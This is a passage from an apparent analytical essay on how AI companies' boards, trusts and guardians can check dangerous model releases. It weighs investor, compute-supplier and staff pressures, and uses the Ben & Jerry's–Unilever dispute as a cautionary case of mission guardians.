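Beniers and colleagues, however, make the optimistic assumption that nobody can forge or hide evidence. A company's managers run most of the tests on its AI models and could leave an awkward result out of the summary, so an advocate for restraint would need direct access to the AI model, and the managers would have to give him time to examine it. Beniers and colleagues also find that it can be cheaper for advocates to work in turn, because the second advocate's bonus can then depend on what the first has found. A spending ministry, for example, argues for a larger budget before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Working in turn either slows the decision or leaves less time for each search,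 and a company racing a rival would dislike the delay and might well shorten the searches instead.

### Four conditions for an effective check

These arguments suggest that an overseer needs four things: information about the danger, a motive to act on it, the authority to act, and the ability to make the decision hold. The advocates model concerns information. Madison's "means" and "motives" correspond to authority and motive, and Persson and colleagues' result depends on both. Madison also wrote that the defence must match the danger of attack, so an overseer's halt has to survive whatever investors, staff and managers do to reverse it.

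An overseer needs all of these to stop a release, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of each. Suppose an overseer has the authority, an 80% chance of learning of a danger, a 50% chance of acting on that knowledge, and a 50% chance of prevailing after acting. The check then works 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much each improvement would help.

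| Change | Calculation | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 20% |
| He always learns of the danger | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |
| He always acts on what he learns | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 | 40% |
| He always prevails when he acts | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 | 40% |
| He always acts and always prevails | 0.8 × 1 × 1 | 80% |

Perfect information helps least here because the overseer is already well informed. A company that sends its overseers longer test reports and changes nothing else would still release three out of four dangerous models. Improving the weakest condition first is usually best, though companies may find it easier to offer reports than to give up power.

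The chances also affect one another. An overseer who expects to lose has little reason to start a dispute that could get him removed. If better legal protection raised his chance of winning to 80%, he might become willing to act 70% of the time, and the check would then stop about 45% of dangerous releases (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). A stronger check might also prevent some disputes, because managers who expected a halt would fix the model before asking for approval. The calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms. An overseer who halted every model would stop all the dangerous ones but leave the company with nothing to sell.

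### What people have proposed for AI companies

Madison described two ways to protect a minority from a majority with a common interest. A society can create an authority independent of its members, or it can include so many different groups that an unjust majority is unlikely to form. Proposals for AI companies divide roughly the same way. Some rely on an independent board of guardians, and others on a multi-stakeholder board with seats reserved for different affected groups.

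Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust follows the first approach. The outside lawyers who helped design it wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment". Anthropic's founders believed safety and commercial success went together and wanted a legal structure that committed the company to both.

The lawyers tried to give the trustees some independence while keeping them close to the company. Trustees can request any information or resources they reasonably need, but the company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who must consult its directors and chief executive before choosing new ones. Madison would have wanted the company to have much less say in those appointments. The lawyers also didn't specify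 what result would show that the experiment had failed.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, emphasised a different aim, saying "Stability is a key" in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and he returned. She thought Anthropic didn't want to fall apart, though she accepted that a similar crisis could happen there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Time in 2024 that the company's "checks and balances" made it much harder for such a crisis to happen.

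Stability would help with the fourth condition if it meant that a decision to halt a model would still stand a week later. But a company can also be stable because nobody on its board opposes the chief executive. Amodei was talking about how to avoid a repeat of Altman's dismissal. That is a reason for a chief executive to like the structure, but it doesn't tell us whether the structure would stop him from releasing a dangerous model.

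*For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure* calls for democratic oversight by a national regulator, civil society, independent academics and the international community, and says that governance must be "multi-stakeholder and multilateral". Its reasons are that investors had a great deal of influence at OpenAI despite its nonprofit structure, and that government ownership has its own dangers, including the use of AI for authoritarian ends or war.

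As a further step in case regulation fails to prevent disaster, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes new laboratories to protect democracy and humanity from dangerous AI and from an unprecedented concentration of power (*Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*). These laboratories would be a counterweight outside the existing companies. They could not veto Anthropic's next release, but a government with capable laboratories of its own would depend less on the company's account of the risks.

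Some industry leaders may be open to such changes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* reports that the project's discussions with leaders of AI companies and civil society groups showed growing discomfort with how much power AI gives to a few people.

The most specific recent proposal, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026), recommends that employees elect a third of the directors in firms with 50 to 1,000 staff, citing Sweden, and half in larger firms, citing Germany. These directors would have the same legal rights and duties as other directors. The proposal covers firms in general and is mainly meant to give workers influence over how AI changes their jobs.

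It would give employees half the board at a large AI developer. That would create a new centre of power, since Anthropic's employees currently elect no directors. But employees at these companies own stock, so their representatives might share the founders' wish to release the hospital model quickly. A director elected by nurses would have a clearer reason to object. However, one such director on a board of twelve could easily be outvoted, and Madison's argument relied on the variety of interests in a whole country, which is far greater than on a single board. Evidence from companies with reserved seats is needed to tell whether they change decisions in practice.

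### What a trustee gains by resisting

Madison's senator fights a president who takes over the Senate's work because the senator has something to lose. An Anthropic trustee lacks that kind of rival interest. He has no shares in the company, but he has no stake in a hospital either, so he loses nothing of his own if he allows the hospital model's release.

The OpenAI Foundation has a different problem, which is that its stake in the company gives it more money for charitable work if OpenAI's products sell well. Its directors cannot keep that money, but they decide how to spend it, and most people who run charities would like them to be larger. Any financial interest the Foundation has therefore usually favours releasing products.

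Madison anticipated part of this difficulty when he called a "self appointed authority" a precarious security, because a power that depends on nobody may side with the oppressors or turn against everyone. He had in mind a much greater authority than five trustees, but the trustees also elect their own successors. Their lack of accountability may be dangerous in itself, as well as a reason to doubt their motives.

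Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011) raise a related objection in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* Checks that reduce what politicians can take for themselves also make them cheaper to bribe or influence. A president who is enriching himself has less need of a rich lobby's money, whereas one who gains little from office may accept a modest offer. The economists used this to explain why voters in some Latin American countries supported stronger presidents. In 2008, 64% of voters in Ecuador approved a constitution that strengthened the presidency.

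Their model concerns countries with weak institutions rather than trusts in Delaware, but the same logic could apply to a trustee who gains little from the position. Even without a bribe, he might be swayed by invitations to important meetings or the hope that a founder would later support his research. These are small benefits, but the position would give him little reason to resist them.

Defenders of the trust can reply that Madison relied on ambition, and ambition is about more than money. People without a financial stake sometimes oppose powerful companies. Cihon, Schuett and Baum recount in their 2021 survey how Google employees leaked information about Project Maven, which used AI to classify drone video for the American military. The employees then signed an open letter against the project, and Google's managers left it. The employees were risking well-paid jobs, apparently because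 they cared enough about something other than money.

One such motive is reputation. A trustee who works in AI safety may want the respect of other researchers more than the approval of Anthropic's founders. This can affect his decision only if those researchers find out what he did. Anthropic could publish each trustee's position on important releases, with enough of the test results for outsiders to judge it. Even then, if he persuades the board to halt the hospital model, outsiders will see the lost revenue but not any attack the halt prevented. He might protect his reputation better by staying quiet, unless the researchers he respects are willing to praise a halt without proof that it was necessary.

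A legal duty could also give the trustees a motive, if breaking it had consequences. The duty would have to specify what they must do when they learn of certain dangers, and someone who gains from restraint would have to be able to enforce it. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that the company's public benefit form gives its board only "a flexibility, not a mandate". The people who can enforce the trust would rarely sue because it was too lenient.

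Duty can also work through conscience, and perhaps Anthropic mostly relies on that. It may have chosen very conscientious trustees. But then the check depends on virtue after all, and it will last only as long as each group of trustees chooses equally conscientious successors.

Reappointment gives overseers a motive to please whoever can reappoint them. In Persson and colleagues' model, voters make that choice, and they suffer when politicians misbehave. At Anthropic the other trustees choose, and they must also hear the chief executive's views, so a trustee who wants to stay has little reason to start a dispute. For reappointment to encourage restraint, Anthropic would have to give the choice to people its models might harm. An association of hospitals, for instance, could appoint one trustee, but it would need to know how she had acted before deciding whether to keep her. She might also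 be too cautious about anything affecting hospitals and pay little attention to other dangers.

Madison's exception for judges suggests the opposite approach of giving each trustee a single long term and a guaranteed budget. Such a trustee would have nothing to gain from pleasing the company and little to fear from opposing it. But this wouldn't create a reason to resist the company, so the trust would still need people who cared about the mission.

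Anthropic might also need somebody to argue in front of the trustees. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates look for evidence because each wants to win, and somebody else decides between them. A disinterested trustee is better suited to deciding than to looking for evidence. Anthropic already has plenty of people with a reason to argue for releasing the hospital model. It could pay a separate team to argue against the release, with direct access to the model and a bonus when the trustees or directors accept its evidence. The team would then have a selfish reason to oppose the release, which the trustees lack, and the trustees would need enough independence to judge the argument fairly.

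## The case that money prevails over the board

A team paid to argue against a release would give Anthropic's trustees better arguments, but not the money, computers and engineers that an AI company needs to survive. Several legal scholars think that whoever supplies these resources will eventually get their way, whatever formal powers the board has.

### How a company drifts

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company could lose its good intentions without anyone choosing to abandon them, which they called "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

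Suppose a listed company refuses to release a model that might help criminals shut down hospitals, and a bidder offers to buy the company and release it. To use invented numbers, a shareholder with $10,000 of stock would receive $11,000. He would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were his alone, but his chance of deciding the outcome is one in ten thousand. The harm counts for 50 cents in his decision, against a gain of $1,000, so he sells. Directors who expect shareholders to behave this way will release the model themselves to keep control of the company. Hart and Zingales thought directors would come to put profit first even without a bidder, because directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares.

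The suggested remedies take power away from shareholders, through unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted versions of both, and a hostile bidder currently could not buy a majority of the general votes at Anthropic. But according to the Harvard chapter, the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers whom the company has paid in equity and cannot replace.

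Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he accepted that a structure immune to drift might be possible, but wrote that "no corporate planner has come up with one", as Board Agenda quotes him. Matteo Gatti explains Tallarita's pessimism in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. If one company wrote a perfect contract against pursuing profit, investors would put their money into a rival with a vaguer one, leaving the strictest company with the least money to build anything.

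### The next funding round

Investors without a vote can still refuse to invest or attach conditions. The New York Times reported that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in October 2024 would become debt unless the company turned itself into a for-profit business within two years. A company has to repay its debts even if it does badly, but it doesn't have to repay its shareholders' losses. The condition therefore made it expensive for the nonprofit to keep its powers, even though the investors could not vote to change them.

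A financing term can weaken an overseer's authority long before anyone disagrees about a particular model. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave investors much of what they wanted by removing the cap on their profits, though it left the nonprofit in control.

The Harvard chapter discusses "flexible low yield paper", which is low-interest debt that converts into equity if the founders abandon the company's mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, so investors would lose money by pushing the company to abandon its mission. The obstacle is raising enough money to train AI models from lenders who will accept low interest for the sake of the mission.

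Some investment also arrives in stages. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, published by a trading platform with its own interest in the stock, puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, including payments that depend on milestones. If one of those milestones were a product launch, a halt for safety reasons would delay the payment as well as the sales.

### The supplier of computing power

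Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft was also a large investor, so it had a reason to oppose halting a model and could punish OpenAI for doing so. This dependence prevents an overseer from making a decision hold. The board might have every right to stop the hospital model, but it would have to reconsider if the company then lost the computers it needed for everything else, including its safety research.

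Anthropic buys from several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to halt its work. Amazon and Google sell it computing power, but they also invest in it, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A delayed release would hurt them as investors but might help them as competitors.

Computing contracts can also put pressure on Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that, according to SpaceX's prospectus, either side could end their computing agreement on ninety days' notice. SpaceX could have threatened to end it, although doing so would have cost SpaceX a great deal of revenue. A supplier with a long contract that guarantees payment has less reason to care whether Anthropic releases a model. But Anthropic must then pay the supplier even when a halt has reduced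 Anthropic's revenue, which gives its directors a reason not to order one.

### The founder who can leave

A charter restricts a company but cannot stop its founder from leaving. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft prepared to hire him, which Tallarita compared to "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Microsoft would have obtained much of what made OpenAI valuable without the nonprofit's restrictions.

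The board's decision would still have been legally valid, but the company it governed would have lost much of its staff. The same could happen with the hospital model if its makers left and built something similar for an employer with no guardians. A trustee who cared only about the patients might then keep the founder and accept the release, because the trust would at least have some say over the next model.

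The shares that give Anthropic's founders a reason to favour the release also give them a reason to stay, since a founder who took the company's knowledge to a rival would lower the value of their own stake.

### Staff who can follow

A founder needs engineers, whose shares can rise in value very quickly. In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for employees to sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. According to the Harvard chapter, equity on this scale makes employees want what investors want.

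Suppose that releasing a risky model has a 90% chance of raising the company's value by half and a 10% chance of destroying it. An employee with $2 million of shares would have $2.7 million on average after a release, so she favours it. An employee with only a salary gains nothing and has a 10% chance of losing his job, so he would rather wait. Neither employee is considering the effects on patients. AI engineers have little to fear even from losing their jobs, because other companies would hire them quickly.

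If enough staff are willing to leave, the board cannot enforce its decision. Equity can also leave overseers less informed, because the safety staff who might warn them own shares too.

The chapter's evidence for this is circumstantial, though, and it presents its account of what happened when OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman as speculation. They may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have trusted him more than they trusted the directors. Staff can also threaten to leave in support of restraint. If half of the engineers said they would resign over the release of the hospital model, their threat would help the trustees.

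As a remedy, the chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. Somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from its purpose might set easy targets, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. But the share awards typically pay out after three years, and some harms might take much longer to appear.

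### What managers tell directors

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had little involvement in the company's daily work, and the Harvard chapter suggests that they may have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react to Altman's dismissal. Directors therefore need to know both how dangerous a model is and how much support a decision would have inside the company, and they learn about both largely from managers.

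A manager who wants to release the hospital model might be more open about a worrying test result with directors who usually take his side. Making directors more independent can therefore give them a stronger motive to act but less information.

Tallarita recommends directors with "cognitive distance", meaning that they see the risks differently from the people building the technology. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because so many members were AI experts. A hospital administrator might notice dangers that engineers overlook, but she would rely on those engineers to explain the test results. Fan and Nguyen, who study the governance of AI startups, propose that the law require these companies to have a board committee on AI safety, which could study the results for longer than the full board can.

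### Directors whom shareholders choose and pay

Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk, another Harvard law professor, had earlier argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that directors of ordinary companies have little reason to help workers, customers or the public at shareholders' expense. Shareholders elect the directors, and companies often pay directors and executives partly in stock. Gatti adds that the markets for capital, executives and corporate control all push managers to put shareholders first. Permitting directors to consider other people therefore changes little, because they still have a motive to favour shareholders.

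This argument fits Meta better than OpenAI or Anthropic, because Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on Meta's board. When a trust or foundation picks most of a company's directors, those directors don't depend on shareholders' votes. But Tallarita thinks directors need more than independence from investors and executives. They also need an incentive to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions, and Anthropic's trustees have little incentive and face little scrutiny.

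Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir argue more broadly against combining the two aims in one organisation. *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2025) is mainly about AI companies as sources of public knowledge. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), they describe companies that put nonprofit oversight over for-profit incentives as structurally incoherent.

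In the hospital case, the company raises money by offering investors a return and then asks its guardians to block the product that would provide it. That is a conflict, but the guardians won't necessarily lose. Banks also promise shareholders returns while employing people to refuse profitable loans that are too risky. But a bank loses money if those loans fail, whereas most of the damage from the hospital model would fall on other people.

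### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

Defenders of Anthropic's structure can reply that a founder-controlled company with plenty of cash does not have to please investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures cited by thezvi. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company was due about $79.4 billion more from its public offering when it listed on 19 November. The total is about $211 billion, ignoring anything Anthropic earned or spent between June and the listing.

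Anthropic also has enormous bills to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including leases of computer chips. Anthropic redacted its own total. A higher estimate of $807 billion mixes commitments with spending that may never happen, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The firmest figure comes from Sean (2026), who reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. That alone exceeds the $211 billion, but the payments are due only as the suppliers deliver.

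Whether Anthropic could afford a halt depends on how much it must pay each year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered the capacity. Anthropic's cash could cover roughly two years of that without any revenue. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so even if a three-month delay to the hospital model wiped out all its sales, it would lose revenue equal to about 8% of the $211 billion. The real loss would be much smaller, because customers could keep using the older models.

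Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a release for a few months, and its directors could not honestly claim that investors left them no choice. Several years of slower growth would be harder to afford. At the third quarter's pace, revenue is about $67 billion a year, and it would have to grow by half just to cover those five deals. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Its finances would allow an overseer to halt one model, but not to make Anthropic release powerful models at half the planned speed.

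The managers whom the overseers are supposed to check also control the cash. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business pressure. He may well mean it, but thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

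### A duty instead of a choice

Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument is strongest against directors who are allowed, but not required, to put the public first. If a binding legal duty instead forbids a director to consider lost revenue, he can refuse an investor's request without seeming disloyal, and someone may be able to sue him if he gives in.

Before its restructuring, OpenAI had a legal framework that required its managers to put safety before profits, according to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026). In a letter discussed by Lawfare, critics of the restructuring objected that decision-makers would no longer have a "primary fiduciary duty" to the charitable mission. The new charter keeps such a duty only for questions of safety and security.

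The older and broader duty didn't stop employees and Microsoft from bringing Altman back in 2023, because it bound the directors but didn't oblige engineers to stay or Microsoft to support the board. The duty was more useful during the restructuring, when OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object. The attorneys general had no similar power over engineers who threatened to resign.

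## The case that independent guardians can backfire

Most critics of these boards expect guardians to give in to investors, founders or staff. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that this can happen, but they also worry about guardians who refuse to give in. They argue that guardians who answer to nobody can cost investors a great deal of money and defeat their own purpose.

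### Agents without principals

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can reward or dismiss the agent. An ordinary company's directors are agents of its shareholders. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because guardians act for society, which can neither pay them by results nor replace them. Shareholders can measure profit, but nobody could sensibly tie guardians' pay to how much they benefit humanity.

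Critics usually conclude that guardians have no reason to resist pressure and will do too little. Fried and Reiter add that guardians have little reason to be careful either. Guardians might become attached to a favourite cause or overestimate their own power, and nobody could correct them. The worst result, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", is that guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Harm to investors alone could be seen as the arrangement working as intended.

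If guardians blocked the hospital model but its makers then left and finished it elsewhere, the investors would lose a product and the hospitals would be no safer.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count the first two as failures. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted two decades before it broke down. At OpenAI, the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had to take him back, and most of them lost their seats.

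### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and gave it a reputation for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. To win the deal, the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to give a board it would not control authority over part of its new subsidiary.

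Unilever owned the whole company but filled only two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors and could remove one another, and Unilever had no vote in either decision.

The agreement gave Unilever control of finances, operations and everything not expressly assigned to the board. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that a majority of its members reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity", and it decided where the company's charitable donations went. But it could not dismiss the chief executive or direct the company's money and employees.

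The documents also listed eleven priorities for the mission, including sustainability, support for cooperatives and opposition to a growth hormone for cows. The priorities could change if they stayed consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which the articles of incorporation called progressive but "nonpartisan". The documents did not name anyone to decide whether a new cause fitted that description, so the board and Unilever could each claim to be following the agreement.

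For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by the board's account Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, a board with no control over money persuaded a multinational to drop a commercial plan. The directors described the episode in a lawsuit fourteen years later and might never have mentioned it if relations had stayed good.

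### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included land that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. From about 2014 campaigners pressed the company's board to end sales there, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in the settlements. Zinger apparently could not comply, because Israeli law bars companies that sell in some places from refusing to sell in others.

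On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Unilever's chief executive for the brand had added to the announcement a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Ben & Jerry's independent board told NBC that it had not approved this promise and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement, so the company was publicly contradicting itself the same day.

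At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the company faced lawsuits in two countries. Fried and Reiter put the early fall in its market value at almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this the board caused. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and a news report cited in the paper's footnotes attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. The pension funds' sales, almost $1 billion according to Gioino, amounted to less than 1% of Unilever's value at the time, about $150 billion. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but the Reuters headline they cite links this to a failed deal with the drug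 company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

The board's failure on its own terms is easier to show. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit from Zinger by giving him the business in Israel and the territories outright, including the Hebrew and Arabic brand names. He had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, but now he could sell the ice cream indefinitely. The board sued to stop the transfer, which suggests that the directors considered it a defeat, though perhaps they could claim a small victory because Unilever kept the English trademarks.

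Fried has disclosed that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, without specifying which dispute or side. The dates and contract terms come largely from documents that anyone can check. The paper's judgments about motive warrant more caution, such as its suggestion that the directors would have wanted to leave Israel altogether even if they could legally have left only the territories. The board's public statement, however, objected to sales in the territories.

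### How Unilever and its successor got free

The board's lawsuit ended in a settlement in December 2022. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. These concessions show that the board still had some bargaining power. Unilever then rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable.

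In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations, failed to pay the almond farmers and suppressed the board's posts about Israel. Unilever denied this. In June 2025 the company stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

Unilever had meanwhile decided to spin off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed its shares in December 2025. Fried and Reiter think Unilever may have done this partly to escape the Ben & Jerry's board. That may have been one reason, but The Independent's *Owner of Ben & Jerry’s shrugs off dispute while ice cream profits melt* puts Magnum's annual revenue at €7.9 billion, and a company would need other reasons to part with a business that large.

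Within days of the listing, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time they had already served. This removed Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing, which left only the two company appointees on the board.

The former directors challenged these changes in court. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). RetailDetail's *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry’s tegen Unilever* reports that the judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. The two that survive in full concern unpaid money, and the case continues against Magnum.

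Five days later Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights and social justice. Cohen said Magnum had appointed them without authority, while a company spokeswoman said Magnum was not involved, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that in September Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Cohen wants to buy Ben & Jerry's back, but Magnum has repeatedly refused.

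This ending complicates the claim that nobody could hold the guardians to account, because their owner removed them by rewriting the bylaws, although the directors dispute its right to do so. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the point but answer that everyone, including Unilever, had behaved for more than four years as if the directors were unaccountable. That is a fair answer about the harm to investors. The removal also means that a guardian's protection may depend on how boldly the owner's lawyers are prepared to act.

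### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Self-appointed guardians have controlled large, profitable companies without this kind of trouble. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes at Hershey and chooses all of its directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. People who hope that guardians will succeed at OpenAI might point to either example.

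Fried and Reiter reply that these bodies want what the other shareholders want. The Hershey trustees must keep funding a school, so a more profitable Hershey helps them do their duty. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors have to put stockholders first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four purposes. The first is to give the company a stable base, which it does by keeping control of the board. The other three are to fund medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific and humanitarian work, and the foundation needs dividends to pay for them.

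| Company | What the mission requires of the company | Can outside investors remove the guardians? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Protect a social mission and the brand, against the owner's wishes if necessary | Not under the 2000 agreement, though Magnum forced them out |
| OpenAI | Ensure that AI benefits humanity, at the expense of profit if necessary | No |
| Anthropic | Balance the benefit to humanity against profit and other interests | Yes, by a supermajority, when the paper appeared |
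| Hershey | Earn money for a school | No |
| Novo Nordisk | Stay stable and earn money for research and charity | No |

If Hershey could profit greatly from a product that endangered hospitals, the trustees' duty to the school would give them a reason to sell it. Hershey and Novo Nordisk are therefore good evidence that self-appointed people can look after a company for a long time, but they provide little evidence about whether such people would turn down money to protect strangers. Fried and Reiter also leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, three companies that mission bodies control, because those companies have no outside investors to harm.

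The OpenAI Foundation is perhaps closer to Hershey than this contrast suggests, because its charitable budget also grows with the company's profits. This is one reason Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. They also expect the current directors to behave differently from their predecessors, and to worry that engineers would take any abandoned projects elsewhere. They think the risk will grow over decades, because nobody can predict who will sit on the board or what they will care about. They base this on Ben & Jerry's, where nobody in 2000 would have imagined a fight over Israel.

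### Letting investors dismiss the guardians

Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy is an override, which they call a "kill switch". Investors might never need to use it, because guardians who know that a large enough majority could dismiss them will avoid decisions it would strongly oppose. Fried told Gioino that guardians subject to an override could still push in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

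Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society" and make them more likely to do too little. Their argument is mainly about the risk to investors, and they write that they do not know whether OpenAI's fully protected guardians are good for society.

They do, however, expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity is in danger, or at least to fear public criticism and government intervention if they interfere. This is plausible for an obvious catastrophe, but harder to assume for the hospital model, whose danger is uncertain.

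Suppose halting the release of an AI model would cost shareholders $5 billion, and releasing it has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, of which lawsuits would make the company pay $20 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, more than the $5 billion cost of halting, so the guardians should halt the release. But shareholders would expect to pay only $2 billion of that damage, so they would gain $3 billion by overriding the guardians. The guardians might foresee this and not order the halt.

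The paper is dated 3 May 2026, before Anthropic revealed its share structure as a public company. Each co-founder then appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the equity, and Fried and Reiter expected a stock market listing to dilute the founders' influence over an override. Instead, the founders held a majority of general votes after the listing, and on thezvi's reading they can use the override together with employees. The paper's case for an override was that investors needed protection from guardians, which doesn't easily apply to founders who already control the company.

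Even before the listing, Anthropic's guardians may have had less influence than their four board seats suggested. Some matters in an unpublished agreement could require approval from a particular investor-appointed director or from 61% of the board, and four of seven directors is only 57%. The paper also lists Daniela Amodei, a founder, among the four directors the trust had appointed as of April 2026, and says common stockholders had elected Chris Liddell. This conflicts with loops's inference that Liddell held one of the trust's seats. If the paper is right, the trust's majority depended on a founder, who is not very likely to ignore the company's financial interests.

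### Too much power, or too little?

The guardians lost in both failures that Fried and Reiter describe. Unilever could undo the licence decision because it controlled the chief executive, the money and the assets. If the Ben & Jerry's board had held a clear veto over selling the Israeli business, like the OpenAI Foundation's veto over selling OpenAI's main assets, Zinger could not have obtained permanent rights without the board's consent. Unilever's investors might have suffered for longer, but the board would have prevented the outcome it most disliked.

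The Ben & Jerry's case therefore also supports giving guardians enough power to enforce their decisions. An override would reduce that power. Fried and Reiter could reply that OpenAI's directors had full legal control in 2023 and still lost, because employees threatened to leave. More legal power would not have solved that problem, and a stronger board can do more damage when it is wrong.

What the guardians were deciding also matters. The Ben & Jerry's directors took a position on one of the most divisive conflicts in the world under a document that called their mission nonpartisan, and Fried and Reiter argue that they went beyond that mission. A director who halts the hospital model, by contrast, can point to test results that other experts can examine. Defining the mission more narrowly could reduce the risk of a repeat while leaving the guardians' power intact. *OpenAI, Anthropic and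 the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) similarly recommends that companies clearly define who has authority and how disputes should escalate. Narrowing the mission would work less well at an AI company than at an ice cream company because, as Fried and Reiter observe, many AI projects raise some question of safety, and a committee limited to safety could still interfere in most of the business.

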